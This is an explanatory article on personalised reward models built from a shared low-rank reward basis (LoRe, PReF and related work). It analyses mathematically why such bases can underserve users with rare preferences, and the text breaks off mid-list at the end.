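# How shared reward bases fit users with minority or unusual preferences

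## What is a shared reward basis?

A shared reward basis is a small set of reward functions that a personalised AI system uses for all its users. Each function takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. The system represents each user by a short list of weights, one per function, and scores responses for that user by the weighted sum. Several groups of researchers proposed this for language models in 2025 as a way to personalise them with little data from each user. The system can estimate a new user's weights from ten or twenty answers, whereas a separate model for that user would need hundreds. However, the functions are learned from the people who supplied the training data, and the system can represent a later user's preferences only as a weighted combination of those functions.

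### Reward models and the Bradley–Terry formula

Developers commonly tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators read a prompt with two responses and pick the one they like better. The developer fits a reward model to these picks. This model is a function r(x, y) that gives response y to prompt x a single number, and the developer trains the language model towards responses with high numbers. The developer can also save compute by skipping this training and instead having the language model write several responses, then showing the user the one with the highest score.

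Annotators supply picks, though, and training needs numbers. The usual bridge is a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. Only the difference in rewards matters, so adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities.

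The developer fits the model by looking for the reward function that makes the recorded picks most probable. This means minimising the sum, over all picks, of the loss log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one. Each pick adds close to zero when the model ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin, and an amount that grows roughly in proportion to the margin when the model ranks the pair wrongly.

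### What one reward does to disagreement

That loss does not record who made each pick. This does no harm if all annotators want roughly the same thing, but it can when they disagree. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a subjective question with two answers, where 51% of people prefer the first and 49% prefer the second. A system that cannot tell users apart can always give the first answer, which leaves 49% of them unhappy every time, or it can alternate in proportion to the votes, which leaves everyone unhappy about half the time.

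The fitted rewards understate how much users disagree. A Bradley–Terry model that matches a 51% to 49% split gives the two answers rewards that differ by log(0.51/0.49), or about 0.04. Anyone reading these rewards will conclude that the answers are about equally good, even though every user may firmly prefer one of them. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect with one user who likes formal responses and another who likes casual ones. Their signals cancel, and the resulting reward serves neither user.

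Barreto and colleagues also give a formula for the loss from averaging. Here z(u) is the probability that user u prefers the first of two answers, and E is the average over users. A system that chooses without knowing the user gives the preferred answer with probability at most max(E z, 1 − E z). A system that learns who the user is before choosing can reach E max(z, 1 − z), which is never smaller. If each user's preference is certain and users split 51–49, the two values are 51% and 100%. The values are equal when all users lean the same way, so the benefit of personalisation depends on how much users disagree.

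At the other extreme, each user could have their own reward model. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in tests with simulated users, such a model needed more than 500 comparisons from its user before it performed well, and few people will make that many.

### The factorised reward

A shared basis is a compromise between one reward for all and one reward each. It writes the reward of user u as

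r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y) = w_u1 φ_1(x, y) + … + w_uK φ_K(x, y)

The functions φ_1 to φ_K are the basis, and they are the same for all users. The vector w_u holds user u's weights. The number of functions, K, is the rank of the model. It is usually small, mostly between two and fifty in published models.

A basis might have two functions, one that scores brevity and one that scores formality. A terse, casual response might score (2, −1) on them and a long, formal one (−1, 2). A user with weights (0.8, 0.2) gives the terse response a reward of 1.4 and the formal one −0.4, so the predicted chance of picking the terse one is about 86%. If the weights are swapped, it falls to 14%. Two people with opposite rankings can therefore share the same two functions, whereas a single reward function could not represent both rankings.

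In practice, basis functions do not come with labels like "brevity". If users' weights may be any real numbers, the functions can even be blended and everyone's weights adjusted to compensate, leaving each user's reward unchanged. Shenfeld and colleagues found this non-uniqueness to be a practical nuisance in training. The data can determine only the span of the basis, meaning all the reward functions that some choice of weights can produce from it. When Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the main directions in a basis they had fitted, it gave descriptions such as informal versus formal, but the simulated users in that experiment had been designed to differ on formality.

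The idea is older than language models. Recommender systems use a large table with a row for each user and a column for each film or product, and almost all of its cells are empty. Collaborative filtering fills them in by assuming that tastes are similar enough for the full table to have low rank, so it can be written as a thin matrix of user weights times a flat matrix of item scores. A person who has rated six films gets sensible predictions for thousands, because other people's ratings have already determined the item scores. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) traces its method to this work on matrix factorisation and to later versions that use pairwise comparisons instead of ratings.

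The "items" are now pairs of a prompt and a response, and there are too many possible pairs to give each one a column in a table. A function φ therefore replaces the matrix of item scores. In practice, φ is a neural network or the top layer of one, and it computes the K scores for any pair, including pairs that nobody has rated.

### Fitting the basis, then fitting the user

In the first stage, the developer fits the functions φ and the weights of many training users together, using picks tagged with an anonymous identifier for the user who made them. The loss is the Bradley–Terry loss from above with w_u · φ in place of r. In the second stage, the developer freezes φ and uses the same loss to fit only a new user's K weights from a few of that user's picks.

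With φ fixed, the second stage is easy. It is a logistic regression in K unknowns, with no false optima for the search to get stuck in, which is why a few answers can be very informative. The difficulty is all in the first stage, which alone determines what the model can express.

The identifiers matter when fitting the basis. Barreto and colleagues tried fitting an ordinary reward model without telling annotators apart, keeping its internal features as the basis, and then fitting weights for 500 new simulated users from ten picks each. This worked no better than giving everyone the same reward, while a basis fitted with the identifiers predicted about 70% of these users' preferences correctly. Apparently the features useful for predicting average opinion do not include the ones on which people differ.

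Barreto and colleagues, Bose and colleagues (LoRe), and Shenfeld and colleagues (PReF) developed this architecture at about the same time. LoRe and PReF have become the usual points of reference, and they differ in ways that matter for users with unusual preferences.

LoRe (for low-rank reward modelling) starts from an existing reward model and removes its last layer. The remaining network, which Bose and colleagues keep frozen, turns any prompt and response into a vector of 4,096 numbers. The basis in their experiments is a single matrix that maps this vector to K scores, one for each basis function. Each user's weights are non-negative and sum to one (the simplex constraint), so each user is a blend of the K functions. In the first stage, the loss is averaged over each user's choices before it is summed across users, so users who made more choices don't count for more. Bose and colleagues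 chose K from a range of 2 to 50 by accuracy on held-out data. With ten functions and a thousand users, there are only about 51,000 adjustable numbers, most of them in the matrix. The accuracies in the LoRe paper were high, but Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, could not reproduce them and report, from correspondence with Bose and colleagues, that a preprocessing bug had affected the figures.

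PReF (personalisation via reward factorisation) puts no sign restriction on the weights, so a user can count a function negatively as well as ignore it. Its basis is a small language model with half a billion parameters and K outputs, eight in one experiment and six in another. Shenfeld and colleagues found the joint fit of the first stage unstable. Since the unknown weights multiply the unknown scores, the loss has many local optima, and the outcome depends heavily on where the search begins. They therefore proceed as follows:

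1. Arrange the picks in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses.
2. Apply a singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the best low-rank approximation of a table, and read off rough starting values for the weights and for the scores of each pair.
3. Train the network to reproduce those rough scores from the text.
4. Adjust network and weights together on the Bradley–Terry loss, with a penalty on large weights to keep the scale under control.

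Step 2 works only if many users have judged the same pairs, and most public datasets lack this overlap. PRISM, a collection of feedback from about 1,500 people in 75 countries, has almost none, so Shenfeld and colleagues had a language model play the participants and generate the missing judgements, fifty per pair. Much of the evidence for PReF therefore concerns simulated users.

PReF also chooses which questions to ask a new user. After each answer, it asks about the pair of responses whose reward difference is most uncertain given the answers so far. Fifteen questions chosen this way were as effective as more than forty random ones, and Shenfeld and colleagues say a new user needs to give 10 to 20 answers.

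### Why the method caught on

PReF's best-known result comes from a study with 28 volunteers. Each saw 30 prompts with two responses and could choose either response or neither. Without the volunteers' knowledge, Shenfeld and colleagues used the first 15 choices to fit each person's weights and the last 15 as the test. In the test, one response was GPT-4o's original and the other was a revision of it. To make the revision, the researchers generated rewrites in various styles and kept the one that scored highest under the volunteer's fitted reward. The personalised responses won 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57.4% to 76.6%.

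That is a good result for fifteen answers, especially against a model that its developer had already tuned to general human taste. The basis was also crude, built from 84 simulated users, each with two traits from a list of seven opposed pairs (verbose or concise, formal or informal, humorous or serious, and so on). Others have taken up the approach. Lee and colleagues call reward factorisation a leading approach to personalised alignment, and they replace each user's single weight vector with a probability distribution that stays wide while the user has given few answers. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) keeps the shared functions and user weights but trains the starting point of the weights, so that a new user needs only one or a few adjustment steps.

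There are two reasons to be cautious about the 67%. The volunteers were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT with a focus on science and engineering, so they are unlikely to represent the full range of human taste. The study also compared the personalised responses only with unrevised ones. If most of the volunteers liked concise answers, for example, revising every response in that one style would also have won a fair share of the comparisons, and the study did not measure how large a share.

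The 67% figure is an average over people. It would be the same if every volunteer preferred the personalised response 67% of the time, or if half preferred it 84% of the time and the other half chose at random. The breakdown that Shenfeld and colleagues give for 25 participants looks more like the second case. Some participants nearly always preferred the personalised response, and another group was close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that because the basis covered only a few attributes, there may have been no way to improve on GPT-4o for some people. A volunteer who cared mainly about worked examples or sources would have had no obvious way to express this through seven pairs of style traits. With so few test choices per person, chance and real indifference must also account for some of the spread, and these explanations can't be separated using the histogram alone.

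### Minority users, idiosyncratic users and the problem

Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) observe in *PAFO* that work on personalised reward models mostly aims at average quality and rarely checks how quality varies across users. Checking this requires some idea of which users are at risk.

A minority user has preferences that only a small share of the annotators hold, while an idiosyncratic user has preferences that almost no other annotator holds. If 5% of a thousand annotators like blunt, unfriendly answers, those fifty people's picks all pull the basis in the same direction, and a developer who notices them can give their picks more weight. A lone annotator who wants every answer written as a dialogue has nobody else's picks pulling the basis that way, and if that person arrives after training, the basis contains no trace of the preference.

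"Minority" and "unusual" here describe preferences, not demographic groups. Someone from a small country or an under-represented age group may like what most annotators like, and a shared basis will then serve that person well, while someone from the largest group in the data may want something very odd. Zhao and colleagues stress that the rarity of a user's preferences is "neither annotated nor necessarily tied to explicit demographic attributes". They measure it by the support rate, which is how much other users agree with that user's choices on average. The two kinds of minority overlap when demographic groups differ in their preferences, but this has to be checked in the data. An audit by age, gender or country can find no disparity even when users with rare preferences are served badly within every group.

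The problem comes from the order of the two stages. The first stage selects K functions that explain the training users' picks well in total, and people with common preferences contribute most of that total. The second stage can fit a new user only by weighting those functions. Some of the resulting error is estimation error, where the weights are off because the user has answered only a few questions. More answers will correct this. But if no permitted weights reproduce what the user wants, even the best weights leave an approximation error that more answers will not remove. Barreto and colleagues write that their model can adapt to a person even if the training data do not reflect that person's preferences. This is true for someone who combines familiar tastes in a new way, but not for someone whose taste has no counterpart in the basis. An average over users shows very little about how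 many such people there are or how poorly the model serves them.

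## When can no set of weights represent a user?

Suppose a personalised reward model ranks 75% of pairs correctly for its average user, but only 55% for one particular user. The low figure could have any of four causes:

- The user's reward lies outside the span. No weights, positive or negative, turn the basis functions into it.
- The reward lies inside the span, but the model's rules forbid the weights that would produce it. The user may need a negative weight, for example, in a model that allows only positive ones.
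- Permitted weights would fit the user well, but the user has answered too few questions for the system to find them.
- The user's answers conflict with one another, so no reward function fits them all.

Several of these can affect the same user, and their effects add up exactly. Let L_u(r) be the average Bradley–Terry loss on user u's picks when reward function r makes the predictions. Let r_any be the function with the lowest loss among all reward functions, r_span the best one in the span, r_perm the best one that permitted weights can produce, and r_fit the one that the system arrives at from the user's answers so far. Then

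L_u(r_fit) = L_u(r_any) + [L_u(r_span) − L_u(r_any)] + [L_u(r_perm) − L_u(r_span)] + [L_u(r_fit) − L_u(r_perm)]

L_u(r_any) is the loss from inconsistent answers. The brackets give, in order, the loss from the limits of the span, from the rules on weights, and from having few answers. None of them can be negative, because each compares a function with the best one in a set that contains it. The first two brackets make up the user's approximation error, and the last is the estimation error. As the user answers more questions, r_fit approaches r_perm and the last bracket shrinks towards zero. No other term depends on the number of answers.

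Barreto and colleagues use "approximation error" for the gap between a model's loss on its training data and its loss on the whole population, which statisticians would normally count as estimation error. Their bound on this gap falls to zero only as the number of raters grows, not when a fixed group of raters supplies more examples. Having too few raters causes estimation error while the developer is still fitting the basis, but once the developer freezes the basis, whatever it lacks becomes approximation error for every later user.

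### Inconsistent answers and too few answers

People don't always give the same answer twice. If a user picks the better of two responses 73% of the time, even a perfect copy of that user's reward function mispredicts 27% of those choices.

Some conflicts go deeper than noise. A user may prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) explains why no reward function fits such a cycle. The reward differences around it always cancel:

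[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0

If a user picks A over B, B over C and C over A, the reward differences for the three picks sum to zero. They therefore cannot all be positive, so any reward function can get at most two of the picks right. The paper covers the pooled preferences of many people, which can form a cycle even when each person is consistent, but the same arithmetic applies to one person.

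Consistent users can also look inconsistent if the basis functions don't capture what their preferences depend on. For example, someone who likes short answers to factual questions and long answers to personal ones would seem to choose at random if the functions did not distinguish the two types of question. LoRe's basis functions take as input only the 4,096 numbers that a frozen network computes from each prompt and response. If those numbers omit some quality, adding more functions will not recover it. In the formula above, this loss belongs to the span bracket, though it looks just like noise in the data.

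Estimation error is easier to recognise because it falls as a user gives more answers. With very few answers, it can cancel the benefit of personalising. Eldagla and colleagues fitted weights for 60 new users from five real picks each and got 65.4% accuracy. They got 66.6% when they gave all of these users the population direction (the part of the fitted reward that is the same for everyone).

Developers can trade one error for the other by changing the rank. More functions widen the span but leave more weights to estimate. Shenfeld and colleagues found that, with forty answers per user, using more than six functions brought little improvement. The singular values of their table of picks also levelled off at roughly six, and they suggest using that point as a quick way to choose the rank.

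### The span and the projection

We can see what a basis misses by writing reward functions as lists of numbers. For M pairs of responses, a user's list records how much higher their reward is for the first response in each pair than for the second. These M numbers are the coordinates of an arrow in M-dimensional space. Each basis function gives an arrow in the same way. The blends of two arrows form a plane through the origin, and the blends of K arrows form the K-dimensional equivalent, which is called their span.

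A user whose arrow lies in the surface is fully representable. For anyone else, the best available reward under squared error is the point on the surface closest to the tip of the user's arrow. It is like the shadow that a stick casts on the floor when the light is directly overhead. Mathematicians call it the projection:

Φw*, with w* = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀr_u

Here r_u is the user's arrow and Φ is a table with M rows and K columns, one column for each basis function. The remainder, e_u = r_u − Φw*, is at right angles to every basis function. By Pythagoras's theorem,

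‖r_u‖² = ‖Φw*‖² + ‖e_u‖²

so the share of the user's reward that the basis misses is ‖e_u‖²/‖r_u‖². This runs from 0 for a user inside the span to 1 for a user whose reward has nothing in common with it.

Most users will be somewhere in between. Take a basis that covers brevity but has nothing to do with worked examples, and a user whose reward is 0.6 times brevity plus 0.8 times worked examples. If the two features vary independently and by equal amounts, the projection keeps the brevity part. That is 0.6² = 36% of the squared reward, and the other 64% is lost. Accuracy suffers less than these figures suggest. If the reward differences follow a normal distribution, the share of pairs that the projection ranks correctly is

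1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

where ρ is the correlation between the fitted and the true differences. Here ρ is 0.6 and the accuracy is about 70%. In a results table, this user would look like someone with slightly noisy preferences.

In real text, features are rarely independent. Responses with worked examples tend to be long, so a basis that covers only length will partly represent a preference for worked examples by giving long responses higher scores. This helps when the system ranks existing pairs, but it helps less when the system uses the reward to write or select new responses, because the user may get long responses without worked examples.

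Published models minimise the Bradley–Terry loss instead of squared error, so their best weights differ somewhat from w*. The same limit applies, because under either loss the weights can only produce rewards within the span.

It is easy to prove that a small basis cannot represent every reward. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) proves this for reinforcement-learning agents that use one compact representation for every task. If the representation has fewer dimensions than there are combinations of situation and action, then for any size of error, one can construct a reward with an error at least that large. The construction takes a reward that the representation maps to zero and multiplies it by a large number. We can conclude little about people from this theorem, because it doesn't show that anyone has such a reward, and because multiplying a reward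 increases the error without changing which response the user prefers.

### A hundred users and two functions

An example shows what happens when some people have such a reward. Of 100 users, 45 care only about feature 1 (say, brevity), 45 only about feature 2 (formality) and 10 only about feature 3 (worked examples). Every user cares equally strongly about their feature and always picks the response with the higher reward. The features vary independently and by equal amounts. The developer can use only two basis functions and wants to minimize the total squared error.

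Each user's reward is an arrow of length 1 along one of three axes, so the total squared reward is 100. Any two functions built from these features span a plane, and a plane in three dimensions leaves out exactly one direction, its perpendicular. Write that direction as (n₁, n₂, n₃), with length 1. A user who cares only about feature j then loses the share n_j² of their reward, and the total error is

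45n₁² + 45n₂² + 10n₃²

The three squares must sum to 1, so the total error is smallest when the left-out direction points entirely along feature 3, where the coefficient is 10 instead of 45. The best basis therefore consists of features 1 and 2, or any two blends of them, and its total error is 10 out of 100.

| Users | Care about | Share of reward lost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | feature 1 | 0% | 100% |
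| 45 | feature 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 10 | feature 3 | 100% | 50% |
| All 100 | | 10% | 95% |

The ten users lose everything. Their best weights are zero on both functions, so the model gives all responses the same reward and can only guess. Suppose each of them now answers a thousand more questions. Those answers have no connection with brevity or formality, so the fit will only confirm the two zeros. Meanwhile the developer sees an average accuracy of 95% and has little reason to look further. (The example shows that the best basis drops the rare feature. Why training on real picks tends to do the same is a longer story.)

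A rank-2 basis can only move the loss from one group to another, because n₁², n₂² and n₃² sum to 1 for every plane. If the left-out direction is equally aligned with all three features, every user loses a third of their reward. The total error rises from 10% to 33%, and everyone's accuracy is about 80% if the reward differences are normally distributed. A third function would remove the loss. But a developer who chose the rank by looking for a levelling-off point, as Shenfeld and colleagues suggest, would see squared singular values of 45, 45 and 10, and might well stop at two.

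The same split between the average and the individual appears in a theorem about a related method. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, give each user their own reward-model parameters but allow these to differ from a common starting point only along k shared directions. They prove an upper bound on how far the system trained for user i falls short of a target system, judged by that user's true reward:

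shortfall_i ≤ c · √( A + (1/ν)√(Σ_tail/N) + b_i )

A collects the terms that shrink as users answer more questions, N is the number of users, and c is a constant. Σ_tail is the sum of the squared singular values beyond the k-th, and ν is the k-th squared singular value divided by N. The last term, b_i, is the squared distance between user i's true parameters and the best rank-k approximation of them. It does not depend on how many questions the user answers.

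In the example, Σ_tail is 10, while b_i is 0 for ninety users and 1 for the other ten. Liu and colleagues also prove a bound for the average user, which can use Σ_tail instead of the individual b_i because the b_i sum to Σ_tail. This total is the same whether ten users lose everything or a hundred users lose a tenth each. The theorem guarantees very little to a user with a large b_i, but an upper bound can't prove that the user will fare badly.

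### When the rules on weights exclude a user

PReF and the model of Barreto and colleagues allow any weights, so they can represent any user whose reward is in the span of the basis functions. LoRe requires the weights to be nonnegative and sum to one (a simplex constraint), so it can represent only rewards that are weighted averages of the basis functions. With two basis functions, this constraint reduces the possible rewards from a plane to the line segment between the two functions.

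Users excluded by the simplex constraint can fare worse than those outside the span. For example, a frozen basis might score brevity and formality, and a user might want long, casual responses, with true weights of −0.5 and −0.5. A long, casual response scores (−1, −1) on the two functions and a brief, formal one scores (1, 1). Under the constraint, the model gives these responses rewards of −1 and 1 whatever the weights are, so it predicts that every user has an 88% chance of picking the brief, formal one. If the two features vary independently and equally, no permitted weights rank more than 25% of this user's pairs correctly. By symmetry, the Bradley–Terry fit settles on equal weights, which rank every pair incorrectly, compared with 50% correct for the ten users in the earlier example. The constraint also rules out setting all weights to zero, so the model must favor some responses over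 others even when it can't usefully predict a user's choices.

That example assumes fixed functions, but training can move them, and if they are well placed the constraint rules out little. On a line, positive weights on the two functions v and −v can point either way. In a plane, three functions 120 degrees apart cover every direction, and in general K + 1 functions can cover all directions of a K-dimensional span. But the training objective favours putting a function on the far side only if some training user needs it there. If every training user likes polite answers to some degree, a LoRe basis may have no blend that penalises politeness, leaving no suitable weights for a new user who dislikes it.

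Eldagla and colleagues tested the constraint on 60 simulated users whose rewards they knew. Each user liked a few out of ten concepts and disliked a few others. A language model wrote 1,200 responses to 60 prompts, covering both ends of every concept. All users judged the same pool, which gave 14,400 picks. If each user had judged only responses written to that user's taste, one common reward could have scored well just by detecting the tailored responses. Eldagla and colleagues kept only pairs on which the user had a clear preference and tested on prompts the models had not seen.

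With one basis function, LoRe scored 0.509, which is chance, while a model with signed weights scored 0.890. LoRe's result was inevitable because its single weight must equal one, which gives all users the same reward. LoRe needed two functions to match the signed model, scoring 0.888. This also fits the theory, because positive weights on v and −v can reproduce what signed weights do with v alone. The sum-to-one rule still limits the multiples of v to between −1 and 1, but this affects only how confident the predictions are, not the ranking.

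With one function and signed weights, a model can produce only two rankings, one the reverse of the other. Since those two rankings predicted 89% of the 60 users' picks, the users must fall largely into two opposed groups, even though their preferences were based on ten concepts. Eldagla and colleagues report that even the signed model matched only about half of the users to their own planted reward rather than someone else's. In another test, they planted a preference in PRISM's response data and had two groups of users want opposite things, so these users also differed only in sign. With fifteen picks per user, accuracy rose from 54% without the planted preference to about 83% with it. These tests measure the effect of forbidding negative weights well, but they provide little evidence about users outside the span, since every simulated user had taken part in training.

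The LoRe paper's simulations could not have detected this problem. Bose and colleagues created simulated users for both training and testing by blending ten existing reward models with non-negative weights that sum to one, so no user could dislike what any of the ten models rewarded. LoRe's constraint on user weights therefore matched these users by construction. The simulations are a fair test of whether the method works when its assumptions hold, but they are not evidence that real people satisfy those assumptions.

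### What it means for a basis to "contain" a value

Researchers often describe a basis by what its functions stand for. Barreto and colleagues write that each learned function can be read as "a criterion used by humans to express their preferences". If the weights are unrestricted, the fit gives no support for this reading, since a basis V with weights w fits no better than the blended basis VR with weights R⁻¹w, for any invertible K × K matrix R:

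(VR)(R⁻¹w) = Vw

In the two-function example from the introduction to this method, the terse response scored 2 on brevity and −1 on formality, and a user with weights (0.8, 0.2) gave it a reward of 1.4. If we replace the two functions with their sum and difference, the response scores 1 and 3, the user's weights become 0.5 and 0.3, and the reward is still 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.4. Eldagla and colleagues point out that a suitable R can give a basis function any degree of similarity to a chosen concept without changing any prediction.

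The span, each user's reward and the population direction are the same for every choice of R, so claims about what a model has learned should rest on them. For example, the claim that a basis contains honesty can mean that some weights produce a reward for honesty and nothing else. Projecting the honesty reward onto the span tests this by showing how much of that reward lies outside the span.

Checking the functions one at a time can make a basis seem to miss a preference it can represent, or seem to cover one it can't. In the example with 100 users, a basis of "feature 1 plus feature 2" and "feature 1 minus feature 2" has no separate function for feature 1, but equal weights on the two functions reward feature 1 alone. A basis of "feature 1 plus feature 3" and "feature 2" cannot reward worked examples (feature 3) without rewarding brevity (feature 1) equally, so the ten users would get at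 most 75% accuracy if the reward differences are normally distributed. An analyst could still report that this basis covers worked examples, because its first function has a correlation of 0.71 with feature 3.

Some methods make the functions less arbitrary. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 name the principal components, the directions along which responses' scores vary most. Rotating the basis does not change these directions, but stretching a function and shrinking its weights to match does. Eldagla and colleagues use the principal axes of the differences between users' rewards, which do not depend on the choice of R. The simplex constraint also narrows the choice of R, because the new weights must still be non-negative and sum to one, but it does not always leave only one option. For example, the functions v and −v with weights 0.75 and 0.25 give a user the same reward as 2v and −2v with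 weights 0.625 and 0.375.

Testing a value against the span requires a definition of that value, which can change with the language model used to produce it. Eldagla and colleagues defined concepts by having a language model write pairs of responses that differed only in the concept, then averaging the differences between their embeddings. When they repeated this for six concepts with a different language model and identical instructions, the two versions of a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.67, where 1 means the same direction. For repetition, the similarity was −0.25, so the two versions pointed in partly opposite directions, although the text from both models looked correct on inspection. The same basis could therefore appear to reward repetition under one definition and penalise it under the other.

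## Why does fitting a basis favour common preferences?

In the example with 45, 45 and 10 users, the best two-function basis leaves out the preference for worked examples because only ten users have it. This can happen without any developer intending it. Training minimises the total loss over all users' picks, so the basis covers a preference only if doing so lowers that total more than covering something else would. How many users must share a preference for the basis to cover it depends on the loss function, the weighting of users, the number of basis functions, their input features, and the penalties.

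### Entry thresholds

Suppose g users share a preference that has nothing in common with anyone else's, and their reward arrows have length s, which measures how strong the preference is. A basis that lacks their direction has a squared error of g·s² on these users. The total error is therefore lowest when the K basis functions cover the K directions with the largest g·s².

Now let the minority be a share q of all users, and let everyone else split evenly between two features, with preferences of strength 1. A two-function basis covers the minority's feature if

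q·s² > (1 − q)/2

If all preferences are equally strong, the minority must exceed one third of users to be represented in the basis. A minority of 10% is represented only if its preferences are more than √4.5, or about 2.1, times as strong as everyone else's. The factor is 3.1 for a minority of 5% and 7 for one unusual user among a hundred.

The figure of one third depends on how the majority divides. If the majority splits evenly over ten unrelated features, any minority above one eleventh of users (9%) gets a function before any of those ten groups does. If the majority cares about only one feature, a minority of any size can have the second function. Adding functions therefore helps a minority only if differences among ordinary users don't take up all of them.

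When preferences overlap, the basis with the lowest total error changes gradually rather than switching at a threshold. Suppose the ten users have the mixed reward from earlier, 0.6 times brevity plus 0.8 times worked examples. A basis of brevity and formality loses 64% of that reward. The basis with the lowest total error tilts slightly towards worked examples, so these users lose 53% instead, and each of the 45 users who care about brevity loses about 1%.

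### What the logistic loss changes

Reward models use the Bradley–Terry loss instead of squared error, and this loss limits how much any one pick can matter. If the basis misses a user's preference completely, the model gives each option in a pair a 50% chance, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, per pick. Perfect prediction gives zero loss, so covering the preference can reduce the loss by at most 0.69 per pick, however strongly the user feels.

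In the original example, users always pick the response with the higher reward, so their picks don't show how strong their preferences are, and only the number of users who share a preference affects the fit. The one-third threshold still holds, but a 10% minority can't get its feature into the basis, however strong its preference, because covering that feature lowers the log loss by 10 × 0.69 per round of picks, while covering a majority feature lowers it by 45 × 0.69.

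Preference strength has some effect again when picks are noisy. If majority users' reward differences follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, they pick their higher-reward response about 68% of the time under the Bradley–Terry formula. In a numerical calculation of the savings, the ten users then need preferences about 4.4 times as strong to displace a majority feature, compared with 2.1 times under squared error. At that strength, the ten users would pick their own higher-reward response about 88% of the time. If majority users pick theirs more than roughly 73% of the time, no strength is enough. The two losses agree only for weak preferences, where the saving per pick grows with the square of the strength.

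### Weighting by user or by comparison

These thresholds give each user equal weight, as does LoRe (Bose et al.), which divides each user's loss by that user's number of comparisons. PReF (Shenfeld et al.) instead sums the loss over all comparisons, and Eldagla and colleagues average it over all comparisons. In both models, a user with 200 comparisons counts twenty times as much as a user with ten.

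Suppose minority users each supply c times as many comparisons as other users. With equally strong preferences and weighting by comparison, the entry threshold in the example becomes

q > 1/(1 + 2c)

If minority users supply half as many comparisons each as other users, they must make up half of all users to get a function in the basis. If they supply twice as many, one fifth is enough. A 10% minority needs more than 4.5 times as many comparisons per person. Even a lone user can get a function by supplying enough comparisons. If the hundred users in the example give ten comparisons each, one more person with an unrelated preference would need to give more than 450.

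Weighting by comparison favours annotators who answer many comparisons, while weighting by user favours those who answer few. Neither rule depends on how rare a preference is. Weighting by user therefore helps a minority if its members tend to answer fewer comparisons than other users, and hurts it if they tend to answer more.

The difference can be large in real data. Eldagla and colleagues used 200 participants from Community Alignment, a preference dataset covering five countries, each with at least 50 usable comparisons. The median was 225, so a participant with 50 counted for less than a quarter as much as the median participant. In one of PReF's datasets, by contrast, every simulated user supplied 100 comparisons, so the two rules are equivalent.

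Weighting by user can protect people with little data, but it also gives the noise in their picks more influence over the basis. Each pick from someone with five comparisons counts forty times as much as a pick from someone with 200, even when it is a mistake.

### Where the search starts

PReF starts its search from a singular value decomposition, a squared-error fit to the table of picks. The table records only which response each user picked, so a strong preference can show up only as consistent picks. Shenfeld and colleagues treat the table as a noisy stand-in for the true preference probabilities and argue that the decomposition still captures the dominant components. But randomness in the picks also produces singular values. If the singular value for a small group's preference is lower than these, the starting basis may miss that preference even when the rank is high enough to include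 it.

The later adjustment on the logistic loss may be slow to repair this. Each pick pulls on the functions with a force proportional to

(1 − P) · w_u

where P is the probability that the model currently gives to that pick and w_u is the user's current weights. Users whose weights are near zero hardly move the functions at all. Their picks do pull on their own weights, but if the functions have no connection with what these users want, the pulls cancel out. Ten users who start with zero weights on the wrong functions can therefore stay there for a long time, until noise happens to tip the balance.

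Once the fit has begun to pick up the minority's preference, the logistic loss favours the minority. Suppose the model gives majority picks a probability of 95% and minority picks 50%. The factor 1 − P is then 0.05 for each majority user and 0.5 for each minority user, so it adds up to 4.5 over ninety majority users and 5 over ten minority users. With a spare function and enough training, the basis can come to include the minority's direction. Training may end before that happens, since developers usually stop when an average stops improving. Eldagla and colleagues, for example, stop when the loss on held-out comparisons levels off.

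When Shenfeld and colleagues started from random values instead, results varied much more from run to run, especially for new users. But they compared average performance, so we can't tell from this which start is better for minority users.

### Choosing the rank

Even a good search can't recover a preference if the developer has chosen too few functions. PReF's rule of thumb is to stop adding functions where the singular values level off, which gave about six in the PRISM experiment. A seventh function that raised accuracy from 50% to 90% for 1% of users would add only 0.4 percentage points to the average, and a developer could easily mistake that for noise.

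*When Collaborative Filtering is not Collaborative* (Liu, Baek and Eliassi-Rad, 2023) applies principal component analysis to data on how often 1,867 users of the music service LastFM listened to 1,529 artists. In this setting, the method gives the same approximation as a truncated singular value decomposition. Each added component lowers the total squared error by exactly the square of its singular value, so the total falls quickly at first and then ever more slowly. But the error for a single artist typically stays high until a particular component is added, and then drops sharply. The most popular tenth of artists needed 78 components on average to halve their error, while the least popular tenth needed 455. For one artist, Claudia Leitte, the error fell below 20% only after more than a thousand components.

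These figures are for artists, not listeners. The decomposition treats rows and columns alike, so listeners with rare tastes could show the same pattern, but that depends on how their tastes overlap with everyone else's. A developer following the rule would stop at the flat part of the overall curve, which is also where the basis is likely to start capturing rare preferences.

### A theorem about discarded minorities

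Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, prove that a recommender system with this kind of stopping rule can serve a majority perfectly and a minority not at all. They start from a table of non-negative ratings and make three main assumptions:

- The majority and the minority like entirely different items and rate each other's items at zero.
- The majority's smallest non-zero singular value is larger than the minority's largest one.
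- The system keeps the fewest components for which the next singular value is no larger than a tolerance α, and α lies between those two values.

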